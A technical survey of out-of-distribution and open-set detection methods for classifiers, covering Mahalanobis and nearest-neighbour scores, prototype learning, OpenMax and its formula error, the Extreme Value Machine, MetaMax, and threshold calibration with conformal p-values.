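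Near unknowns, which closely resemble a known class, are harder to detect with the Mahalanobis score. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) proposes a relative version of the score. This version fits one more normal distribution to all the training data, ignoring the labels, and subtracts the squared distance to that distribution's mean from the usual score.

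For example, suppose two classes of equal size have means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and each class has a variance of 1 in both directions. The training data as a whole then have a variance of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically.

| Input | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance to all the data | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), a class mean | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0), midway between the classes | 9 | 0 | 9 |
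| (3, 3), directly above a class mean | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |

The last two inputs are equally novel under the ordinary score. The relative score is unaffected by vertical displacement, because the classes do not differ vertically. This helps if the vertical direction reflects something irrelevant, such as lighting. But the relative score cannot detect an unknown class that differs from the known ones only in that direction, because it gives that class the same score as a class mean.

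The relative version has improved little on the ordinary score for large image classifiers. In Müller and Hein's tests, it accepted 41.8% of unknown images on average, against 42.5% for the ordinary score. With normalised embeddings it did worse, accepting 38.9% against 34.9%. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that it works less well in high dimensions, where correlations are hard to estimate.

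### Distance to the nearest training examples

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids both class means and normal distributions. The method normalises the training embeddings and stores all of them. For a new input, it computes the distance to every stored embedding, sorts the distances and uses the $k$-th smallest as the novelty score:

$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

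With $k = 1$, a single odd training example can make its surroundings look familiar. With a larger $k$, an input looks familiar only if several training examples are nearby. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the same distance for each example in the reference data to judge what counts as far.

Storage and search use the most resources. The table gives the storage needed for $C$ classes and $n$ training examples, and the size when $C$ = 1,000, $n$ = 1.2 million, $d$ = 1,024 and each number takes four bytes.

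| Novelty score | Numbers stored | Approximate size | Multiplications per input, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean or cosine, class means | $Cd$ | 4 MB | $Cd$ |
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | $Cd + d^2$ | 8 MB | $Cd + d^2$ |
| Mahalanobis, covariance per class | $Cd + Cd^2$ | 4.2 GB | $Cd^2$ |
| $k$-th nearest example | $nd$ | 4.9 GB | $nd$ |

With a shared covariance, Mahalanobis distance takes little computation because one linear transformation of the embedding turns it into Euclidean distance. An exact nearest-neighbour search takes over a billion multiplications at this scale, although approximate search is much faster.

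The nearest-neighbour score needs more computing resources, but in Müller and Hein's comparison it accepted 48.9% of unknown images on average, more than either version of the Mahalanobis score. However, it makes no assumption about the shape of a class, an advantage that matters most when a single mean describes the class badly.

### When one prototype is not enough

Suppose half the examples of a class lie near 0 and the other half near 10. The mean is 5, where the class has no members. An unknown input at 5 gets a novelty score of 0, while every real member gets a score of about 5, so no threshold can accept the members and reject the unknown. The nearest-neighbour score separates them correctly, as do two prototypes, one for each cluster. Methods that use several prototypes need a way to choose them. Sun and Dong describe a method that searches for varied, high-quality prototypes in each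 class before it trains the embedding.

Using the same distance threshold for every class also causes errors when some classes are more spread out than others. If one class has a standard deviation of 1 and another of 5, a common radius of 3 accepts nearly all of the compact class but rejects many members of the scattered one. Using one covariance matrix for all classes causes the same problem. When Müller and Hein set the threshold to reject 5% of images from known classes, the rejected images came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. After they normalised the features, the rejected images came from 728 classes.

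With few examples, the mean is unreliable. The average of $n$ independent examples typically misses the true centre by $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the distance between the centre and a typical member. With four examples, that is half the distance. Shi, Qi and colleagues (2025) developed *ProtoConNet* under competition rules that allowed four training images per class. They divided each class into four clusters and picked the image nearest the centre of each to cover the class's variety. They then added altered copies and averaged all the images into one prototype, so the class still had to fit around a single point. Images that fail the similarity test go to CLIP, which labels them. The reported accuracies include those labels, so they do not measure how well the rejection works on its own.

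### Prototypes learned with the network

A class mean depends on where ordinary training happens to place the examples. Prototype learning trains the network to gather each class around a chosen point. In convolutional prototype learning, one of the methods that Sun and Dong describe, the prototypes $s_k$ move during training along with the network. A typical loss for an example of class $y$ is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{-\lVert z-s_y\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert z-s_j\rVert^2}} + \lambda \lVert z-s_y\rVert^2$$

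The first term rewards an example for being closer to its own prototype than to the others. It does not keep the class compact alone, for the same reason that softmax gives false confidence far from the data. If the prototypes are at 0 and 4, an example of the second class at 20 has a first term of almost zero, but the second term adds a penalty of $256\lambda$, which pulls the example back toward its prototype.

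Class anchor clustering fixes the prototypes in advance. It uses the list of $C$ class scores as the embedding and places the anchor for class $k$ where score $k$ has a set value and the other scores are zero. All anchors are then equally far apart. According to Sun and Dong, this worked better for open-set recognition than letting the prototypes move freely.

Reciprocal point methods give each class a point that represents what lies outside the class, and training pushes members of the class away from it. An input that stays close to all the reciprocal points fits no known class. A later version also generates artificial unknowns and trains the network to reject them. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) interpret both kinds of training as moving known classes away from the centre of the space, where unknown inputs tend to fall.

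Sharma and Mourya (2026), in *Beyond the Simplex*, analysed how the arrangement of prototypes affects rejection. Several earlier methods place them at the corners of a regular simplex, which generalises the equilateral triangle: every corner is equally far from every other. A simplex with $C$ corners needs at least $C - 1$ dimensions. These methods score an input by a ratio,

$$U(z) = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest prototype}}{\text{average distance to the other prototypes}}$$

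and accept it if $U(z) \le \theta$. Far from all the prototypes, the ratio approaches 1. Sharma and Mourya proved that for any $\theta$ below 1 the accepted region is finite, whether or not the prototypes form a simplex.

That region can still include open space. With prototypes at 0 and 4 and $\theta = 0.5$, the second class covers everything from 2.67 to 8. It extends 1.33 from its prototype towards the other one, but 4 in the opposite direction, where there is no data. The rule accepts an input at 8, which NNO with a radius of 3 rejects.

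Sharma and Mourya also studied balanced prototypes, which lie equally far from the origin and average to zero. These exist in any space of two or more dimensions. If the embeddings of unknown inputs point in uniformly random directions, the share the system wrongly accepts falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. With eight classes and $\theta = 0.5$, 27 dimensions are enough to keep this share below 1%. In a simulation with four classes, eight dimensions and $\theta = 0.2$, the system accepted none of 5,000 random unknowns.

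Real images behaved differently. With four known classes of small photographs and eight dimensions, the ratio score had an AUROC of only 63.9%, presumably because unknown objects share features with known ones, so their embeddings do not point in random directions. A nearest-neighbour score with $k = 50$ reached 82.6% on the same embeddings and 81.3% on embeddings from an ordinary classifier. In this test, learning the prototypes therefore added about 1 point, while changing the score added about 19. The ratio score did match the best alternative on one of the five datasets, a set of tissue images.

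Crowding also reduces accuracy when there are many classes. Eighty classes cannot form a simplex in eight dimensions, and fixed balanced prototypes reached only 35% ordinary accuracy, compared with 61% for a standard classifier. Letting the prototypes move during training restored accuracy to 61%. All these experiments used small networks and eight-dimensional embeddings, so the differences might be smaller with larger networks and embeddings.

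### Embeddings trained on a sphere

Some methods normalise embeddings during training as well, so that the network can separate classes only by direction. Pilarek and colleagues trained their vein recogniser this way with a triplet loss. Each triplet consists of an image $a$, another image $p$ of the same finger and an image $b$ of a different finger:

$$\max\left(0,\ \lVert z_a - z_p\rVert - \lVert z_a - z_b\rVert + 0.3\right)$$

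For each image, the loss is zero once the image of a different finger is at least 0.3 farther away than the image of the same finger. At each step, the program takes four images of each of 16 fingers and trains on the hardest cases by pairing each image with its farthest match and nearest non-match. To enrol a finger, the program averages a few of its embeddings and normalises the result.

On a dataset of 600 fingers, the system had an AUROC of 99.7%. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, was 1.6%. On a dataset of 360 fingers with four images each, the AUROC was 79% and the equal error rate was 32%. Pilarek and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of data, since the smaller dataset has 1,440 images and the larger has 12,000 (or 6,000, a figure they give elsewhere). That is unlikely to be the full explanation,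 because the equal error rate was 13% on a hand-vein dataset with only 1,782 images.

Averaging an input's similarity to its three nearest prototypes reduced the AUROC from 99.6% to 88.9%, because each finger had only one prototype and the average therefore included similarities to other fingers. Using several neighbours helps only if a class has several stored points.

Another method, CIDER, spreads the classes out over the sphere during training and then applies the nearest-neighbour score. Müller and Hein's results suggest how much such training can matter. They include an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls examples of the same class together and pushes others apart, comparing only their directions. The nearest-neighbour score accepted 68% of unknown images with the ordinary network and 47% with the contrastive one. The plain Mahalanobis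 score, which ignores how the network was trained, accepted 50% with the ordinary network and 96% with the contrastive one. Normalising the contrastive network's embeddings lowered this to 45%.

### Feature collapse

A distance score cannot distinguish an unknown input from a known one if the network gives them the same embedding, a problem that *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls feature collapse. Both inputs are then the same distance from any given prototype or training example.

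Ordinary training does little to keep unfamiliar inputs away from known categories in a network's feature space. Suppose a network learns only to tell lemons from limes. Colour is enough for the task, so the network may ignore shape and texture and place a yellow tennis ball close to the lemons.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves a related result for an idealised network whose representation $z$ keeps all the information about the label $y$ and as little else about the input $x$ as possible. Formally, the network minimises $I(x;z) - \beta I(z;y)$, where $I$ measures how much information two variables share. Suppose all the training data come from one domain, such as X-rays, and the features $x_d$ that identify the domain are independent of those that determine the label. Then the optimal representation has $I(x_d; z) = 0$, so it keeps nothing that would distinguish an X-ray from a photograph.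 Real networks do not minimise this quantity exactly, so the theorem describes a tendency and does not show that every network discards these features.

In neural collapse, the embeddings of each known class shrink towards their mean late in training, and the class means approach the corners of a simplex. The embeddings of ten classes then vary in only nine dimensions, however wide the network is. The within-class covariance matrix also approaches zero, so its inverse magnifies tiny differences.

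Researchers disagree about whether neural collapse, the tight clustering of known inputs by category, helps detect unknown inputs. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) builds a detector on it. Tight clusters make unknown inputs easier to detect, but only if those inputs fall outside the clusters. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes neural collapse as harmful and cites work by Haas and colleagues as evidence. Müller and Hein, however, describe work by Haas and colleagues as suggesting that early neural collapse may improve detection.

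One remedy for feature collapse is to constrain the network so that different inputs keep different embeddings. In a test reported in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapped without this constraint and separated with it. The separation rules out feature collapse only for the inputs tested.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer studied the max logit, the largest class score before softmax, which is not a distance. For class $k$, the logit is a weighted sum of the features in the embedding, $\sum_j w_{jk} z_j$. A low maximum suggests an unknown class. Their familiarity hypothesis is that the score works mainly because unknown objects lack the features of known classes, rather than because the network detects anything new in them.

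In a network trained on six kinds of object, images of known classes had about 10 features with an activation above 1, compared with about 6 for images of unknown classes. Unknown images also tend to have shorter embeddings, although Müller and Hein found that this difference in length does not hold for networks in general.

Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and held out seven others. To find out which features respond to the object itself, they blurred the object in each image but left the background sharp. If blurring reduced a feature's activation, the feature responded to something in the object. They also worked out why 857 images of unknown objects had higher or lower max logits. Nearly all the variation came from features that respond to the object and count in favour of the predicted class. In the image with the lowest max logit, weak activation of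 these features lowered the score by 6.2. Features that count against the class and become more active when the object is missing lowered it by 1.1, and all the others by less than 0.2.

This supports the hypothesis, but the detector was weak, with an AUROC of 67%. The same analysis shows that it failed because the unknown images with the highest scores activated the familiar features more strongly than average. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this problem the "familiarity trap", in which a classifier confidently mistakes a new category for a similar known one.

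Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions:

- **The max logit should beat Mahalanobis distance**, because it weighs features separately for each class. It did so in all five comparisons, by 18 to 36 points of AUROC.
- **Hiding a known object should make it look unknown.** When they blurred the known objects, the AUROC fell from 67% to 54%, close to guessing.
- **Training on extra classes should help**, because the network has to learn more features. With ten known classes, adding 80 others to the training raised the AUROC of the max logit from 76% to 89%. Mahalanobis distance reached only 59% on the same embeddings.

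Newer results complicate the first prediction. Across Müller and Hein's 44 classifiers, the max logit wrongly accepted 49.0% of unknown images, more than the plain Mahalanobis score did. The kind of unknown seems to matter. Müller and Hein report results for each set of unknown images separately for three of the classifiers. With all three, the max logit beat plain Mahalanobis distance on hard unknown classes chosen by Sagar Vaze and colleagues, who also defined the ImageNet unknowns in Dietterich and Guyer's test, but lost to it on images of textures, which look much less like the known classes.

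Embedding length may explain part of the disagreement. When unknown images have short embeddings, the max logit tends to be low, which correctly marks them as unknown. The plain Mahalanobis score can wrongly mark the same images as known. One of Dietterich and Guyer's Mahalanobis results was an AUROC of 45%, worse than guessing, as would happen if the score tended to rank unknown images as more familiar than known ones.

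If the hypothesis is right, a detector can also miss an unknown object because there is a familiar one in the same image. The familiar object activates the familiar features and keeps the max logit high. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately.

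## How does OpenMax turn distance into a probability of "unknown"?

OpenMax, introduced in Bendale and Boult's *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), replaces the softmax step of a trained classifier. It measures how far an input lies from the highest-scoring classes. If the distance is unusually large, it moves part of their scores to an extra class, "unknown". Unlike NNO, which used the same radius for every class, OpenMax fits a separate curve to the largest distances within each class, an idea from extreme value theory.

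### Why only the largest distances matter

Suppose the members of two classes lie an average of 10 units from their class means, but the most distant member is at 12 in one class and 30 in the other. An input at 20 would be out of place in the first class but unremarkable in the second. The average distances are equal, so only the far end of each distribution distinguishes the two classes. Few examples lie there, so it helps to know what shape the distribution should have at that end.

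Extreme value theory describes such shapes. The Fisher-Tippett theorem is the counterpart, for maxima, of the central limit theorem for averages. Let $M_n$ be the largest of $n$ independent draws from one distribution. If $M_n$, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges to a fixed distribution as $n$ grows, that distribution must belong to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reversed Weibull. Only the reversed Weibull has an upper limit. Its mirror image, the ordinary Weibull, describes the smallest values of a quantity that has a lower limit.

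A second theorem covers all the values above a high threshold, not just the maximum. As Vignotto and Engelke (2018) explain in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, the amount $y$ by which such values exceed the threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution,

$$H(y) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. OpenMax uses a Weibull curve instead. For class $j$, the curve gives the share of the extreme distances that are below $d$:

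$$F_j(d) = 1 - e^{-\left(\frac{d-\tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}}$$

It is zero up to the shift $\tau_j$ and then rises towards 1 at a rate that depends on the scale $\lambda_j$ and the shape $\kappa_j$.

The theorems do not quite justify this choice. The ordinary Weibull is a limit for the smallest values, but OpenMax fits it to the largest ones. OpenMax also fits several values from one sample, a case for which the theory prescribes the generalised Pareto. Vignotto and Engelke raise this second objection against a related method, the Extreme Value Machine, and it applies equally to OpenMax. The practical effect may be small, because a Weibull curve with an adjustable shape can follow many kinds of tail. A more serious limitation is that the theory describes only how far known inputs stray from their class, not where unknown inputs fall.

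### Fitting the curves

OpenMax measures distance between activation vectors. An activation vector $v = (v_1, \dots, v_N)$ is the list of scores that the network gives the $N$ known classes before softmax. Bendale and Boult chose this vector because the scores of related classes tend to rise together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores of other sharks, whales and large fish, but not those of birds or baseballs. An image that raises the hammerhead score without raising the scores of these related classes has an unusual activation vector, however high the hammerhead score is.

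The first of the two algorithms runs once, after training:

1. Run the training images through the network and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each class $j$, average the activation vectors of the remaining images to get the mean activation vector $\mu_j$.
3. Compute the distance from each of these images to $\mu_j$.
4. Fit a Weibull curve to the largest distances, which gives $\tau_j$, $\lambda_j$ and $\kappa_j$.

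The number of distances in step 4 is the tail size, which Bendale and Boult set to 20. In an example from the notes to their program, the network correctly classified 1,224 of the 1,300 training images in one class, so the curve is fitted to the most distant 1.6% of them. If $F_j(d) = 0.9$, the input is farther out than roughly 18 of those 20 images, and therefore farther out than all but about two of the 1,224.

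OpenMax uses a combination of Euclidean and cosine distance. Cosine distance alone would leave open space uncontrolled, because a point can lie in the same direction as the class mean and still be far away.

### Moving the score to "unknown"

The second algorithm runs on every new input. In a form that works, its steps are:

1. Sort the classes by activation and take the $\alpha$ highest.
2. For the class $j$ in position $i$, compute the share of its activation that it keeps. All classes below the top $\alpha$ keep everything, so their $\omega_j$ is 1.

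$$\omega_j = 1 - \frac{\alpha + 1 - i}{\alpha}\,F_j\left(\lVert v - \mu_j \rVert\right)$$

3. Multiply each activation by its share: $\hat v_j = v_j\,\omega_j$.
4. Give everything removed to the unknown class: $\hat v_0 = \sum_j v_j (1 - \omega_j)$.
5. Apply softmax to the $N + 1$ revised activations.
6. Answer "unknown" if the unknown class comes out on top, or if no class reaches a minimum probability $\varepsilon$.

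The fraction in step 2 is a rank weight, which makes the correction strongest for the top-ranked class. An input should resemble the class it activates most, but it need not resemble the class ranked tenth.

For example, suppose three classes have activations of 8, 3 and 1, and $\alpha = 2$. The input is far from the mean of the first class, with a Weibull value of 0.9, and fairly close to the mean of the second, with a value of 0.2.

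| Class | Activation | Rank weight | Weibull value | Share kept | Revised activation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.001 |
| Second | 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.008 |
| Third | 1 | none | none | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Unknown | none | none | none | none | 7.5 | 0.989 |

The activations add up to 12 before and after the revision. Ordinary softmax would have given the first class a probability of 0.99, and OpenMax gives almost exactly that probability to "unknown" instead.

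### An error in the printed formula

The published version of step 2 is different:

$$\omega_{s(i)} = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\,e^{-\left(\frac{\lVert x - \tau_{s(i)} \rVert}{\lambda_{s(i)}}\right)^{\kappa_{s(i)}}}$$

Here $s(i)$ is the class in position $i$, and the exponential is the Weibull survival function, $1 - F$, which falls with distance. Taken literally, the formula therefore lowers a class's score most when the input is at the class mean. With survival values of 0.1 and 0.8 and the same rank weights, the scores in the example would be 7.2, 1.8 and 1, with 2 for "unknown", and the classifier would accept the input as the first class with a probability of 0.99. The formula also subtracts the shift $\tau$ from the input, but according to the accompanying text it should use the distance to the class mean.

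That text names the cumulative function $F$, and the released program multiplies each activation by 1 minus the product of the Weibull score and the rank weight. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) likewise explains that the unknown activation should be high when the shares $\omega$ are small. The error has still spread to *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (Yoshihashi, You and colleagues, 2018), which names the cumulative function but writes out the survival function. Sfeila's *MeROS* package (2024) reimplements OpenMax but departs from the printed algorithm because of apparent errors in it.

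The printed rank weights also depend on whether $i$ starts at 0 or 1. If it starts at 1, the weights for $\alpha = 2$ are 0.5 and 0. Even with the correct Weibull function, the first class in the example would then keep 4.4 and "unknown" would get only 3.6, so the input would be accepted as the first class with a probability of 0.58, unless $\varepsilon$ was higher than that. Starting at 0, or using $\alpha + 1 - i$ as above, gives weights of 1 and 0.5. With $\alpha = 10$, the choice matters less, because the leading class gets a weight of 0.9 or 1.

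### Is the result really a probability?

The 0.99 in the example does not mean that 99% of such inputs come from unknown classes, because OpenMax never estimates how common unknown inputs are and its result depends on the size of the activations. Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017), in *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, call this kind of output a pseudo-probability. The library pytorch-ood skips the final decision and uses the unknown class's activation as a novelty score.

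Bendale and Boult offer a proof that thresholding the unknown probability controls open space risk, measured in the space of activation vectors. They argue that the Weibull function rises steadily with distance, so the theorems from their open-world paper apply. But they overlook the sign of the activations. Suppose a network's activations were all lower by 10, in both training and use. The distances and the softmax probabilities before revision would stay the same. The example would start from −2, −7 and −9, and the revision would give −0.2, −6.3 and −9, with −2.5 for "unknown". Taking away 90% of a negative score raises it, so the first class would now win with a probability of 0.91. If all the activations are negative, an input can be arbitrarily far from every class mean and still be accepted as a known class. The guarantee therefore needs a further condition, such as positive leading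 activations.

### The test on 80,000 images

Bendale and Boult applied OpenMax to AlexNet, an image classifier that gets about 57% of ImageNet's 2012 validation images right. They tested it on three groups of images:

- 50,000 validation images from the 1,000 known classes.
- 15,000 images from 360 classes that were in the 2010 edition of ImageNet but not in the 2012 one.
- 15,000 "fooling" images, which an algorithm had generated to get near-certain scores for a class although people see nothing of the kind in them.

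Of the 80,000 test images, OpenMax classified 3,450 more correctly than softmax with the best rejection threshold and 9,847 more than the unmodified network, which the paper reports as gains of 4.3% and 12.3%. The unmodified network cannot reject anything, so its 57% accuracy on the known images is about 36% on the whole test. Rejecting every image would score 37.5%. If correct rejections count as correct classifications, OpenMax reached about 48% and softmax with a threshold about 44%. OpenMax had an F-measure of 0.595, compared with 0.407 for a 1-vs-set machine trained on the same activation vectors.

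OpenMax's settings came from a search on separate data that included some images of unknown classes. Revising the top 10 classes worked best, and revising more made almost no difference because lower-ranked classes have little activation to lose. The tail size mattered more. In the supplement to the conference version, Bendale and Boult (2016) tested tails of 10 to 50 and found that longer tails led OpenMax to reject more unknown and fooling images but also more known ones, and that the F-measure fell beyond 20. A longer tail includes more ordinary distances, so the curve starts to rise closer to the class mean.

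OpenMax rejected fooling images more easily than real images of unknown classes, because the method that generates fooling images raises one class's score without reproducing the usual pattern of scores across the other 999. Real images from an unknown class that resembles a known one have a pattern close to that of the known class. For example, OpenMax labelled a subway train, an unknown class, as a streetcar with a probability of 0.64, while softmax gave that wrong label 0.52. Bendale and Boult expected this weakness, since a single mean per class does not capture fine differences between similar classes. They expected the same weakness with adversarial images, which carry nearly invisible changes meant to cause an error. OpenMax rejected a hammerhead altered to pass as a scuba diver, but they predicted that it would miss one altered to pass as a great white shark.

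OpenMax also wrongly rejected some images of known classes, including a photograph of a gyromitra, a kind of mushroom, that softmax had labelled correctly with a probability of 0.999. The network had misclassified many of these rejected images, often because they showed several objects. A picture of an agama lizard and a jeep matched neither class mean, but OpenMax accepted each object when the picture was cropped around it.

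### The Extreme Value Machine

The Extreme Value Machine (EVM) of Rudd and colleagues slightly predates OpenMax, but it uses extreme value theory more thoroughly. OpenMax fits one curve per class to distances within the class. The EVM fits one per training example, to half the distances between that example and the nearest examples of other classes. These are the smallest values of a quantity that cannot go below zero, so the ordinary Weibull is a more natural choice. The probability that an input $x$ belongs with example $x_i$ is

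$$\Psi_i(x) = e^{-\left(\frac{\lVert x_i - x \rVert}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}}$$

This time the survival function is the right one, because the probability of belonging should fall with distance. With $\lambda_i = 5$ and $\kappa_i = 4$, that probability is 0.94 at a distance of 2.5, 0.37 at 5 and 0.006 at 7.5. The EVM assigns the input to the class of the example with the highest probability, or labels it "unknown" if that probability is below a threshold.

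To save space, the EVM drops examples that others of the same class cover with a probability of at least 0.5. On ImageNet it kept 74,845 of 255,224 examples after learning 200 classes. Like NNO, it can add classes in batches, which it does by fitting curves for the new examples and repeating the selection. With features from AlexNet, it beat NNO on accuracy and F-measure at every stage of the ImageNet test. On a smaller test with letters, it did about as well as the best earlier method, an SVM with Weibull calibration, using a model about a tenth of the size.

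The best tail size for ImageNet was 33,998, about half of the training examples in the first batch. It is hard to call half of a sample its extreme values, and Rudd and colleagues acknowledge that the theory provides no principled way to choose the tail size.

Vignotto and Engelke found a deeper problem with the EVM, which uses the distance to other known classes to estimate how far a class extends. Suppose all members of one class lie within 1 of the point 0, and every other known class is about 100 away. The margins are then about 50, so the EVM accepts inputs from an unknown class at 20 as members of the class at 0. OpenMax would compare the distance of 20 with the spread of the class itself. Vignotto and Engelke's own classifiers use only the distances from the new input to the training examples, not the gaps between known classes.

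### Generative OpenMax and MetaMax

OpenMax became a common baseline, later including work on harmful text, and several methods tried to improve on it by changing one of its parts. Yoshihashi and colleagues changed the space in which it measures distance. To counter feature collapse, they trained the network to reconstruct its input as well as classify it, and they included the compressed codes used for reconstruction in the distance calculation.

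Generative OpenMax trains the network on artificial unknowns. Ge and colleagues trained an image generator on the known classes and used it to produce mixtures of them. They kept the mixtures that an ordinary classifier did not assign to the dominant class in the mix, and used them to train an additional "unknown" class. The Weibull step is the same as in OpenMax, with one more class. In tests on handwritten digits and symbols, this raised accuracy on unknown inputs by nearly 10 percentage points over OpenMax. On the digits, plain softmax trained with the artificial images was competitive with OpenMax, so much of the benefit seems to come from the images rather than the Weibull curves.

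The approach assumes that unknown classes share features with the known ones. In the ideal case, a generator trained on the digits 2 to 7 produced shapes resembling 8 and 9. On ImageNet, the mixtures looked unrealistic, and Ge and colleagues saw no obvious improvement over OpenMax.

*MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) fits a Weibull curve for each class to the activations that its training examples give to all the other classes, rather than to distances from a class mean. With $N$ classes, each example supplies $N - 1$ numbers instead of one distance, so the fit has more data. Across three networks and four image datasets, MetaMax's F-measure was always higher than OpenMax's, by 2.4 to 6.6 points. MetaMax was also far less sensitive to the tail size. On one dataset, varying it from 2 to 30 changed the F-measure by less than 0.001.

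MetaMax loses the link between distance and the probability of "unknown". It never reduces the highest activation, so the activation for "unknown" comes only from what is subtracted from the other classes. In the example with activations of 8, 3 and 1, "unknown" gets at most 4, so the first class keeps the highest activation however far the input is from the training data. MetaMax can reject an input that activates several classes at once, but not one that strongly activates a single class, as many fooling images do.

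## How is the rejection threshold set, and what can it guarantee?

Nearly every method described so far ends by comparing a score with a threshold. A designer can use held-out examples of the known classes to choose a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate close to a stated target. The designer cannot do the same for the detection rate without assuming something about the unknown classes.

### Two meanings of calibration

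"Calibration" can mean making a classifier's confidence match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommends temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by a constant $T$. The designer picks the $T$ that makes the correct labels of held-out data most likely. Dividing by $T$ doesn't change which class has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out.

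This does little for unknown inputs, because the held-out data contain only known classes. In the example with prototypes at 0 and 4, a temperature of 2 lowers the largest share for the input at 2.5 from 0.88 to 0.73, but the input at 20 still gets almost exactly 1. With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence, so a threshold can only separate them in the same ways as before.

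The other meaning, which matters more here, is choosing a threshold with a stated error rate. Raw distances don't show where to set it. Muhr, Affenzeller and Küng (2023) note in *A Probabilistic Transformation of Distance-Based Outliers* that the same score can be ordinary in one dataset and extreme in another. They convert distances into probabilities, which makes a threshold easier to interpret. Because the conversion keeps the ranking the same, it cannot improve the separation between known and unknown inputs.

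### Thresholds from known data

The most direct procedure is to compute novelty scores for held-out known inputs and set the threshold so that a chosen share of the scores, say 5%, lies above it. *RSAJEV* (2026), a classifier for satellite and aerial images, sets its threshold this way. The procedure requires no unknown examples and no assumptions about how the scores are distributed. The inputs must be held out because training pulls the network's own examples towards their classes, so a threshold fitted to those examples would reject too many new inputs from known classes.

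Another common rule sets the threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations. Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026) use it in *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* to identify drones from their radio signals. They give each class its own threshold on Mahalanobis distance and describe it as a 99.7% confidence boundary, assuming that the distances are roughly normal. That figure counts both tails of the normal distribution, but only large distances lead to rejection, so the rule would flag about 0.13% of known inputs if the assumption held. Distances often have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution. For normally distributed embeddings in two dimensions, the rule flags 0.56%. If the shape of the distance distribution is unknown, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the false alarm rate is at most 10%.

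The rule can fail much more badly if the same examples supply both the covariance matrix and the distances. With 200 normally distributed examples of a class in 100 dimensions, the fitted matrix follows the sample so closely that new members of the class lie about 1.4 times as far from the mean as the original examples. The rule then rejects about 98% of these new members.

A designer also has to choose between one threshold for all classes and one for each. A shared threshold needs less data, but most of the false alarms may fall on a few widely scattered classes. Separate thresholds even out the false alarm rates if every class has enough held-out examples. ImageNet's validation set has 50 per class. Even a threshold at the highest of 50 scores has an expected false alarm rate of 1 in 51, or about 2%, so meeting a target of 1% per class requires assumptions about the shape of the score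 distribution's tail.

Sharma and Mourya make such an assumption. For their ratio score, they derive a shared threshold from the class that needs the most room:

$$\theta = \min\left\{1,\ \max_y\left(m_y + \tau_y\sqrt{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}\right)\right\}$$

Here $m_y$ is the average score of class $y$, $\tau_y$ describes how far its scores spread, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated false alarm rate. For a rate of 1%, the square root is about 3.03, so the formula resembles the three-standard-deviations rule. Sharma and Mourya warn that the guarantee fails if the designer estimates $m_y$ and $\tau_y$ from validation data without adding a safety margin. If one class is scattered enough, the formula gives $\theta = 1$. The ratio can never exceed 1, so the system then meets its target for known inputs by rejecting nothing.

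Systems with two novelty scores need two thresholds. *Who Trained This Adapter?* (2026) describes a system that traces stolen adapters, which are small sets of weights that specialise a larger model. The system allows 5% of known inputs to be rejected and allots 2.5% to each threshold. If a system rejects every input that fails either test, this split keeps the total share of known inputs rejected at or below 5%, however many fail both.

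### Conformal p-values

Conformal inference turns the percentile rule into one with an exact guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show how to apply it to any novelty score $s$. The designer develops the score on one set of known inputs and then computes it for $n$ others, the calibration set. A new input $x$ gets the p-value

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

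where the count is the number of calibration inputs that score at least as high as $x$. The system flags $x$ if $p(x)$ is no greater than the target false alarm rate. With 999 calibration inputs and a target of 1%, it flags an input when at most 9 of them score as high.

To prove this, suppose the new input comes from a known class and we rank its score with the other 999. If the thousand inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely, the new one is equally likely to take any of the thousand ranks. The system flags it only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a 10 in 1,000 chance. Ties can only make a flag less likely. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. The argument does not depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the network is.

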